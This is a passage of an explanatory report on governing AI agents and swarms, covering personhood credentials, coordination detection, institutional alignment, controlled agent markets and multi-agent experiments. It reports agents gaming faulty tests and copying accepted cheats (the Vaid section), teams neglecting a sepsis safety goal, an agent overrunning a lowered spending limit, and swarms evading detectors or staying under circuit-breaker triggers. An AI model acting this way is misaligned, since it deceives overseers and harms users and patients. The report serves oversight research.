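Credentials can also exclude people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online lack identification, and that fingerprint or face checks raise privacy risks of their own. If one person in twenty could not get a credential, a platform with a million users that required one from everyone would shut out about 50,000 people, possibly far more than the number of fake accounts it removed.

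Issuers can also refuse people credentials. A government could deny them to its critics, and even a pseudonymous system might frighten dissidents who have to show a passport to join it. Allowing several issuers would reduce this power, but a person could then collect one credential from each. With five issuers, the property developer would need only ten people to pose as fifty residents. Schroeder and colleagues still count stronger proof of origin among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, provided that people can verify themselves and still post anonymously.

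### Finding coordination by its pattern

Detection does not need the operator's cooperation. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan live traffic continuously for coordination that would be unlikely among independent accounts. A detector might flag 200 accounts that repeatedly reply to the same posts within seconds of one another, or that take up the same new talking point in the same order. With this method, the platform does not have to judge whether political claims are true.

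Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million accounts are coordinated, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 coordinated accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only 32 per cent of its flags are right. The table varies two of the assumptions and keeps the 95 per cent catch rate.

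| Coordinated accounts | Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 950 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 2% | 95,000 | 18,000 | 84% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |

A second detector could check the flagged accounts. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, 96 per cent of the accounts that both flagged would be coordinated. But the two would probably make some of the same mistakes. For example, trade union members who all use the same assistant to write posts on the evening of a strike vote will look coordinated to almost any detector. If the second detector repeated half of the first one's false alarms, that share would fall to 48 per cent.

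If only 32 per cent of flagged accounts are fake, banning them all would silence about two genuine people for each fake account removed. Milder responses are easier to justify. A platform could ask only the flagged accounts for a personhood credential. If one genuine user in twenty had none, this would affect about 990 people, compared with the 50,000 who would be shut out if every account needed one. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest optional "AI shields", which label posts likely to come from swarms and let users hide them. They acknowledge that a swarm could corrupt the shared feedback behind these labels by falsely reporting its opponents.

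The figures of 95 and 2 per cent are assumptions, and the real rates are hard to measure. Operators seldom confess, so investigators rarely know which flags were right. The conflicting estimates of how much humans directed activity on Moltbook had the same weakness. Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated swarms in artificial networks. This would give researchers a known answer to check against, but a simulated swarm can use only the tactics its designers thought of.

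Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to adapt too, by training swarms to imitate the statistical pattern of genuine grassroots campaigns. The researchers therefore aim to make manipulation harder, more expensive and more likely to be exposed, and do not expect to stop it entirely. For example, having to spread posts over days to avoid detection slows a swarm down.

### An independent observatory and less profit from fake engagement

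Platforms have mixed motives for finding fake accounts, because those accounts can inflate the engagement figures that attract advertising. Companies that sell detection have the opposite incentive. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international institutions that would set common standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports. Researchers would use narrowly defined data to protect users' privacy, and combine it with journalism, reports from civil society and whistleblowers' accounts. Regulators could use the observatory's reports in their own cases.

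An observatory would help settle disputes such as how far to trust Cyabra's count of fake accounts in the US midterms, though it would still depend on platforms for data. Schroeder and colleagues want governments to secure access to this data and require audits of detection systems, but they warn that officials could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. As an alternative to direct orders, they suggest barring non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores. They also expect resistance from politicians, who are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation.

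Schroeder and colleagues also propose making manipulation less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that malicious swarms spread, discount artificial engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Governments and platforms would also try to disrupt the businesses that sell fake likes and comments. Wrongly flagging a genuine user would do less harm under these measures than under a ban, because the user would lose some reach or income but could still post. The measures would probably work best against people who run AI influencers for money from views. A foreign government does not need advertising revenue, although it would get less for its money if fake likes no longer pushed its posts up the rankings.

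### Which routes of influence the measures reach

The measures differ in how much they help a person who consults several chatbots, a reader of a forum full of fake accounts, a member of a group that includes agents, and someone whose agent prepares or carries out decisions.

| Measure | Several agents addressing one person | One operator posing as many people | Agents as members of a group | Agents preparing or carrying out decisions |
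|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Reach it, but people usually know already | Reach only operators who comply | Reveal which members are agents | Cover an agent's dealings with people, but not hidden filters |
| Agent identifiers | Show who runs each agent | Reach only operators who keep them | Show whom each agent acts for | Tie each action to a principal |
| Personhood credentials | Do little | Limit the number of accounts | Can keep agents out or limit their number | Can confirm that a person stands behind an agent |
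| Detection of coordination | Does little | Reaches it, with many false alarms | Helps only if agents act in concert | Does little, since private dealings leave few public traces |

Fabricated consensus gets the most attention, while agents that prepare decisions get less than their influence warrants. Article 50 of the EU AI Act creates a duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI, but the European Commission excludes recommender systems and decision-support systems whose output users can see but not respond to. Article 50 would therefore not require anyone to tell a tenant that their landlord follows a pricing program.

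The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their rankings, which might help someone understand why certain hotels come first. That explanation would not help a renter whose own agent dropped every flat without a floor plan. Identifiers would record which agent sent a rental application and for whom, but not which flats the agent had left out. Labelling every action would also do little to help a reviewer who has thousands of them to check.

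None of the measures corrects an error that several honest systems share. Five assistants from different companies can all be labelled as AI, carry valid identifiers and answer verified people, and still recommend the same wrong medicine. There would be no missing label, false persona or hidden operator to find. A detector that picked up the similarity might flag the people who repeated the advice online.

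## Institutions for populations of agents

Labels, identifiers and detectors give people information about individual agents or sets of accounts. Some researchers also want to govern the settings in which agents interact, by giving agents defined roles, common rules and other agents that check their work. Courts work similarly, since a trial follows the same procedure whoever the lawyers are.

### The case for institutional alignment

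The broadest argument comes from Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the idea of a "singularity" in which a single machine mind improves itself until it far surpasses humanity. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligence has grown through social organisation. Language, writing, law and bureaucracy let groups do what no member could do alone.
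2. AI will grow in the same way, through many agents and people working together.
3. Developers mostly correct a model by having people rate its responses and training it to produce the kind they prefer. This resembles a parent correcting a child, and it cannot scale to billions of agents.
4. Human societies depend less on individual virtue than on lasting institutions, such as courts and markets, that define roles and rules.
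5. Agents therefore need institutions of their own, including AI systems that check one another.

Evans and colleagues call this institutional alignment. They think an agent's identity will matter less than its ability to fill a role, as in a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles. In their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI checks whether another branch of government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would fill some of the roles. Without such systems, they argue, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to detect collusion between AI trading platforms.

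### How well the argument holds up

The historical claim is partly convincing. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy, which shows that an organisation can do more than any member understands. It does not show that only organisation mattered. Individual ability must have mattered too, since a thousand chimpanzees could not run a granary however they were organised. But the case for institutions needs only the weaker claim that organisation makes a large difference.

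The evidence that AI will develop socially is less direct. In earlier work, Evans and colleagues found that the models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reason in text that resembles a debate between several perspectives, and that encouraging this style made the models more accurate. However, these debates happen inside one model, which one developer trains and tests as a unit, so the finding is compatible with a future dominated by a few very capable systems. Separate agents also don't always do better: a single coordinator mostly outperformed them in the *Worse Together* simulations. Still, many agents already interact, and they need some rules whether or not they become the main source of progress.

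The claim that correction cannot scale is the weakest, because developers can correct the models that agents run on rather than each agent. If a billion agents run on ten models, developers have ten models to correct, and each correction reaches every copy that receives the update. Training can also make a large difference. In the cheating experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules in all 84 cases in which they saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, while agents running some other models usually copied it.

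A narrower version of the claim still holds. Corrections do not reach people who keep running an old open-weight model on their own computers. A developer can also miss a flaw, which every copy of the model then shares. Reid and colleagues note that this has no equivalent in a workforce of independently minded employees. A model that behaves well alone may also behave differently in a team, so correcting it in isolation may not be enough.

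Shared models also weaken the comparison with a courtroom. A judge and an attorney are different people with different training, interests and reputations. If copies of one model fill both roles, much of the independence disappears even though the procedure stays the same. Human institutions also rely on consequences such as dismissal, and Reid and colleagues point out that these do not deter agents, whose identities may last only as long as a task. The consequences have to fall on the people or organisations behind the agents.

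AI systems that check one another are useful only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose two auditing systems each miss 10 per cent of the faults in companies' hiring software. If their errors are independent, both will miss 1 per cent of the faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, as Hossain and colleagues found among three leading models, both will miss about 6 per cent, so the second auditor still helps, but far less than its accuracy suggests.

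### Polycentric governance and three tiers of control

Evans and colleagues cite *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political economist Elinor Ostrom, as a source for institutional alignment. Ostrom is also closely associated with polycentric governance, in which several overlapping bodies make rules and none has final authority over the whole. Along a river, for example, farmers might agree on when each may irrigate, towns might limit pollution and a fishing association might set the season. Each body can act on the part it knows best, and the others can carry on if one fails, but nobody can order all of them to act together.

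Reid and colleagues apply the idea to agents that meet on the open internet, where no central body governs them. They distinguish this setting from two others by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents that interact:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in an insurer's internal system for processing claims.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as an online marketplace.
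- In open environments, agents meet strangers without shared rules, and any common standards are voluntary.

Reid and colleagues examine attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation in each setting. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent has a mandate from a principal for what it does. Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible enough for responsible people to understand it and intervene. Evaluation means establishing whether a system is fit for its purpose, before and during use. The table shows who can act on each practice.

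| Practice | One organisation in control | Several organisations under shared rules | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The organisation logs every agent's actions and gives each running copy an identifier | Each organisation signs records of its own agents' actions, and the shared framework supplies common identities and a tamper-evident log | Organisations can identify their own agents, but nobody can issue identities to all agents |
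| Authorisation | The organisation rechecks permission at each sensitive action | Organisations review their agents' major commitments, and the framework can impose a cooling-off period | Organisations can cap their own agents' spending and numbers, but nobody can shut down every runaway copy |
| Oversight | The organisation limits each reviewer's workload and gives reviewers the power to stop agents | Organisations watch their own agents, and the framework monitors the whole population | Organisations see only their own agents, and nobody has to keep agents' messages readable |
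| Evaluation | The organisation tests all its agents together | Participants test their agents together in a shared environment | Organisations test against hostile strangers, but cannot prove that a stranger lacks a hidden ability |

A purchase shows why the settings matter. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If both agents belonged to the same company, a manager could cancel the deal. On a marketplace, the seller also has a claim, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would give the company time to notice the mistake. On the open web, there may be no dispute process and no easy way to find out who the seller is.

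An organisation's AI system can come to include outside agents without the organisation noticing. For example, a company may build a chatbot for human customers, test it thoroughly and treat it as an internal system. If a customer then sends an agent to use the chatbot, the system includes an agent the company does not control. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat such agents as untrustworthy by default. The safest option is to give the company's own agent a narrow task and few tools, but that also makes it much less useful.

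Agents with broader freedom would have to rely on voluntary standards, and much of the infrastructure these need does not yet exist. The technical standards for verifying an agent's identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this with secure web connections, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt offered free, automated certificates. Withdrawing an agent's credential is also difficult when no central provider is in contact with everyone who might check it. Existing systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

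An operator can manipulate a reputation system by creating many identities that praise one another, or by dropping an identity with a bad record. Language models that summarise reviews also tend to give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. Reid and colleagues say that no reputation system in use solves both problems. Agents may also be building much of the infrastructure they use. The UK AI Security Institute studied a common kind of server that offers tools to agents, and found signs of AI authorship in 6 per cent of these servers in early 2025 and in 62 per cent a year later. An agent that consults a public directory of tools may therefore be relying mostly on the work of other agents.

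Polycentric governance could still help without covering everyone, because an organisation that turns away unrecognised agents protects itself whatever others do. It works less well for problems that spread across platforms. To stop a compromised tool from spreading, for example, many operators would have to withdraw it at once, and Reid and colleagues find that no body has brought them together to plan this. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that stopped other people's transactions in an emergency.

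### Controlled markets for agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a more centralised answer in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of which is generally intelligent alone. For example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth write the report. Tests of individual agents might not detect what the network can do.

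They argued this partly on economic grounds, since a specialist is often good enough and cheaper than a leading model. They also noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks that take people three hours. Single agents now handle much longer tasks, which weakens that part of the case. The safeguards they proposed could be useful even if such a patchwork never forms, because groups of ordinary agents can also collude or set off a crash.

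The proposal has four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation such as liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues expect each layer to fail sometimes, but think the layers would be robust together if their failures were largely uncorrelated. That assumption needs checking if several layers use similar AI models.

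A controlled market would keep agents away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, except through monitored gateways. People would check outputs such as payments before they took effect. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is valuable only because it affects the real world, and that any access that allows useful work also allows harm. Agents might also produce more requests than people could check. Commerce has already moved ahead of this plan. Reid and colleagues report that in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise agents to complete purchases.

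Every agent in the market, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identifier tied to its legal owner. An agent would build a reputation from its past behaviour and could quickly lose access after breaking trust. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence.

The bond's effect depends on how often the overseer catches cheating. Suppose an agent's owner can gain $500 by cheating and the overseer catches 20 per cent of cheats. The bond must exceed $2,500 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the overseer makes the same errors as the agent and catches only 5 per cent, the bond must exceed $10,000. Honest small businesses might be unable to afford a bond that large, so poor oversight would also favour large firms.

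Circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when something unusual happened, as they do on stock exchanges after sharp falls. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shopping agents move their users to the cheapest energy supplier at once. The supplier raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next one. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden rise in transactions could trigger higher fees or limits on the fastest agents. In a severe case, the whole market would pause all non-essential activity until overseers had worked out what was wrong.

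Agents might learn to stay just below a fixed trigger, so Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping some triggers secret and changing them, much as auditors do not reveal every check in advance. But if a market stops a trader's agent under a secret rule, the trader cannot easily show that the rule was unfair or that the monitor applied it wrongly.

Safe agents could also lose business because their checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates, which would help if customers paid more for certified agents. They call for tests of several market designs, starting with narrow uses, and say many of their measures are not yet fully developed. They report no experiment and support these markets with reasoning and comparisons with finance.

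### Seven governments rebuilt from agents

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, tested how agents perform when organised like seven historical political systems. In their version of Tang dynasty China, some agents draft a plan, another can send it back for revision, and six "ministries" carry it out in parallel. The Mongol Empire version is a chain of specialists who pass work along. In the version of Edo-period Japan, a coordinator divides the task among largely independent agents. In the US federal version, a reviewer can reject the work at any of five points, and a rejection ends the task.

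Fei and colleagues tested each design and a single agent with three models on 23 tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars. The table shows average scores for five of the eight set-ups. A score of 100 means full marks on every task.

| Set-up | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol Empire | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
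| Edo Japan | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| US federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |

Each model did best with a different design, and the best design for MiniMax was the worst for Gemini. With Kimi and Gemini, the single agent beat five of the seven institutions. Fei and colleagues emphasise a 57-point gap between the best and worst set-ups on MiniMax, but that gap includes the single agent, which did worst. The gap among the seven institutions was 45 points.

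In the Tang design, the reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row when the agents ran on Kimi, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps without approval. With MiniMax, the same reviewer soon approved the plans. Adding a reviewer helped when the other agents could meet its standards, but otherwise wasted effort.

On a harder set of 104 tasks, the gap between the best and worst set-ups shrank to 8 to 12 points, and the designs that had done best on the first set often lost their lead. Fei and colleagues ran each combination only once, so differences of that size could be largely due to chance. The much larger gaps on the first set are harder to attribute to chance, although 23 tasks are too few to rank the designs precisely.

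These results are weak evidence about the governments themselves, because the designs differ in the number of agents, each agent's persona instructions and the number of steps, as well as in who may overrule whom. But the experiment gives a reason to doubt that one set of institutions will suit all agents. A rule that works well with this year's models may need retesting after the next update.

### One agent with responsibility for safety

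Good institutions should also lead agents to act safely when safety conflicts with another goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating at least 27 of them at $4,000 each would bring the average to $1,080 or more.

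In some runs a single agent built the program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only about 1 and 5 points with the two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An operator therefore could not have used tests of a single agent, or the team's behaviour on another task, to predict how a team would behave.

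Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, typically running each combination of model and remedy about 30 times. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. A group chat somewhat helped the two most capable models on the sepsis task.

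Naming one coding agent as safety lead worked better. The lead could change any agent's files and had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. On the sepsis task, averaged across the models, a lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. A safety document that the manager wrote before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination was the most reliable remedy on both tasks, although Opus 4.6 teams were still 8 points behind the single agent on the news task.

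The researchers explain the gap by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the harm or try to fix it. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, 84 per cent of the difference between single agents and ordinary teams disappeared. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the behaviours were not assigned at random. The labels for the behaviours may also be biased, because the language model that assigned them had been told how each run ended. On the news task, the three behaviours explained much less of the difference.

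This can happen without anyone intending harm. Each coding agent kept to its own part of the job, which is usually what a user wants. A lead agent also helped in the *Worse Together* simulations, but Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and their safety lead came from the same model as the rest of the team. A lead would be less useful against a fault that the model cannot recognise at all.

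### When a system accepts a cheat

Vaid's experiments examined how teams share information about earlier work. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. Their instructions were not to tailor code to particular tests and to report a task they could not complete properly. Of the agents that worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule.

In teams, each agent could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

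That comparison could exaggerate the effect, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to do the same. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in some records and not in others. One accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1. Many agents of the first model cheated even without an example to copy, partly because of a single sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Of the lone agents who received only that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

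Rejecting a cheat after the fact gave limited protection. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 cheated anyway. The reviewer recognised these clear breaches even though it used the same model as the other agents, but a rejected cheat still showed other agents a method that worked.

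Warnings helped more when they came early. After a teammate's warning in the group chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if nobody had labelled the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it. In networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater led to 30 per cent of agents cheating three rounds later. The figure was 12 per cent when other planted agents posted warnings.

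Separating tasks also seems to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 per cent against 32.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Another option would be to keep rejected cheats out of the shared record, though nobody has tested whether this stops agents from copying them. Overseers would still need to see every cheat. Tomašev and colleagues already propose giving only approved overseers access to records of security flaws and incidents, and Vaid's results suggest another reason to do so, since other agents may behave better if they see no cheats.

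Most of the 20,111 agents ran on the same model, and every task was a programming problem. Agents in a sales team or a hospital might copy less, or copy other things. But the same risk could arise wherever agents learn from a record of what the system has approved. For example, a booking agent might read how earlier agents got around a customer's spending limit.

### Who appoints the checkers

Evans and colleagues propose that government and private AI audit each other, and that different branches of government check one another. This avoids an endless chain of auditors, but it provides little protection if the bodies checking one another all license the same model. Buying from different developers would help less than it appears, because leading models from different companies also share many errors.

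Someone also has to choose the AI auditors and decide what they look for. A minister who dislikes discrimination rules could appoint a hiring auditor that rarely finds discrimination. Human institutions face the same problem and manage it with fixed terms, published reasons, appeals and, ultimately, elections. A named person must be accountable for choosing AI auditors, and the public must be able to remove that person. Otherwise only machines would check other machines, and nobody outside the system could correct a mistake the machines shared.

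Tomašev and colleagues see a related danger in central control. Whoever captures the body that manages identities, reputations and circuit breakers could switch off the safeguards or use them against rivals. Spreading control among several bodies reduces this risk but makes the rules harder to enforce. They also suggest that licensed private auditors could compete to certify agents. Competition could improve the auditors' methods, but companies might prefer the most lenient auditor.

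An organisation can test a reviewer without building a more capable one. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known faults in the work that reviewers check and measuring how many they catch under a normal workload. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted faults, the organisation knows roughly how much to rely on that reviewer. The method works for both human and AI reviewers, and giving two reviewers the same planted faults would show whether they miss the same ones. It cannot measure how well reviewers would catch a fault that nobody thought to plant.

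Evans and colleagues insist that people remain in the loop, but they do not explain how people would keep up with billions of agents. Reid and colleagues suggest automating checks of minor, reversible actions and reserving some decisions for people so that they do not lose the skill of making them. Both measures would be easier in a company than in a public institution, where citizens may reasonably object that a decision officials consider minor is important to them.

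### When the rules influence people's choices

An institution that governs agents also affects the people who depend on them. If a shopping agent is allowed to deal only with sellers above a certain reputation score, whoever designs the score helps decide which shops its user sees. The user never chose the threshold and may not know it exists, and so is in the same position as the renter whose agent drops flats without floor plans.

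A proposal by Tomašev and colleagues shows how this could happen even with good intentions. To discourage agents from filling a shared database with copies, they suggest charging a fee for each entry, with a higher fee if it closely resembles existing ones. But a second inspector who independently finds that a bridge is safe will write nearly the same thing as the first, and her report is valuable because she checked for herself. The fee would discourage such reports along with the copies, so later readers would find one report instead of two. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that the fee would have to suit the context.

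Tying every agent to a verified owner could shut people out, as could personhood credentials. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White praise India's digital infrastructure for giving hundreds of millions of people access to financial services. But they also report that when its biometric identity system failed to recognise people, some of the poorest lost food rations, pensions or welfare payments, and that low-caste, tribal and migrant communities suffered most. The system covers more than 1.3 billion people, so even a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would affect more than a million.

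This objection does not show that agents would be better off without institutions, because search engines, marketplaces and app stores already decide much of what people and their agents see, and people have little say in their rules. The practical question is whether people affected by a rule can find out what it is, contest it and get it changed. Weyl and colleagues propose permanent audit trails for government decisions made with AI, and public legal models that would help citizens challenge the state at a speed and cost similar to the state's own. Similar rights could apply to a reputation score or a circuit breaker, although keeping any trigger secret would limit those rights.

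Evans and colleagues also want public AI auditors to have explicit values such as equity and due process. Stating these values openly is better than hiding them, but they can conflict. An auditor that gives priority to equity might stop a hiring program as soon as its results look unequal, while one that gives priority to due process might first let the company respond. Choosing between them is a political decision that will change who gets interviews. The sepsis experiment involved a similar choice. A program that catches more cases also costs more, and the researchers treated the single agent's balance between the two as the standard for the team. In a hospital, people with authority over the budget and patient safety would need to set that balance.

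### Measuring effects on people

The three experiments on institutions measured what agents did and had no human participants. Fei and colleagues scored completed tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues scored programs and written proposals, and Vaid counted submissions that broke a rule. These outcomes can matter to people, since patients could die if a hospital used a program that missed sepsis. But the experiments do not show how an institution changes the judgement of a person who reads the agents' work.

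An institution that improves the agents' average accuracy could leave people more exposed to the agents' remaining mistakes. A team with a safety lead might produce better reports, but its readers might then check them less carefully. A panel of agents that had to settle its differences before answering could make fewer mistakes, but the people it advised would no longer see a dissenter, whose presence made people much more likely to keep a correct answer of their own.

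Researchers could test this by giving human committees the same decision and the same set of agents under different rules. In some committees the agents would answer separately, in others they would agree on one answer first, and in others a lead agent would report both the answer and the main disagreement. The researchers would then measure how often the committees decided correctly and how often they rejected the agents' advice when it was wrong. The study would need many committees. The facilitation experiment by Córdova and colleagues came close, but it tested one agent's role in a discussion, not rules for a population of agents.
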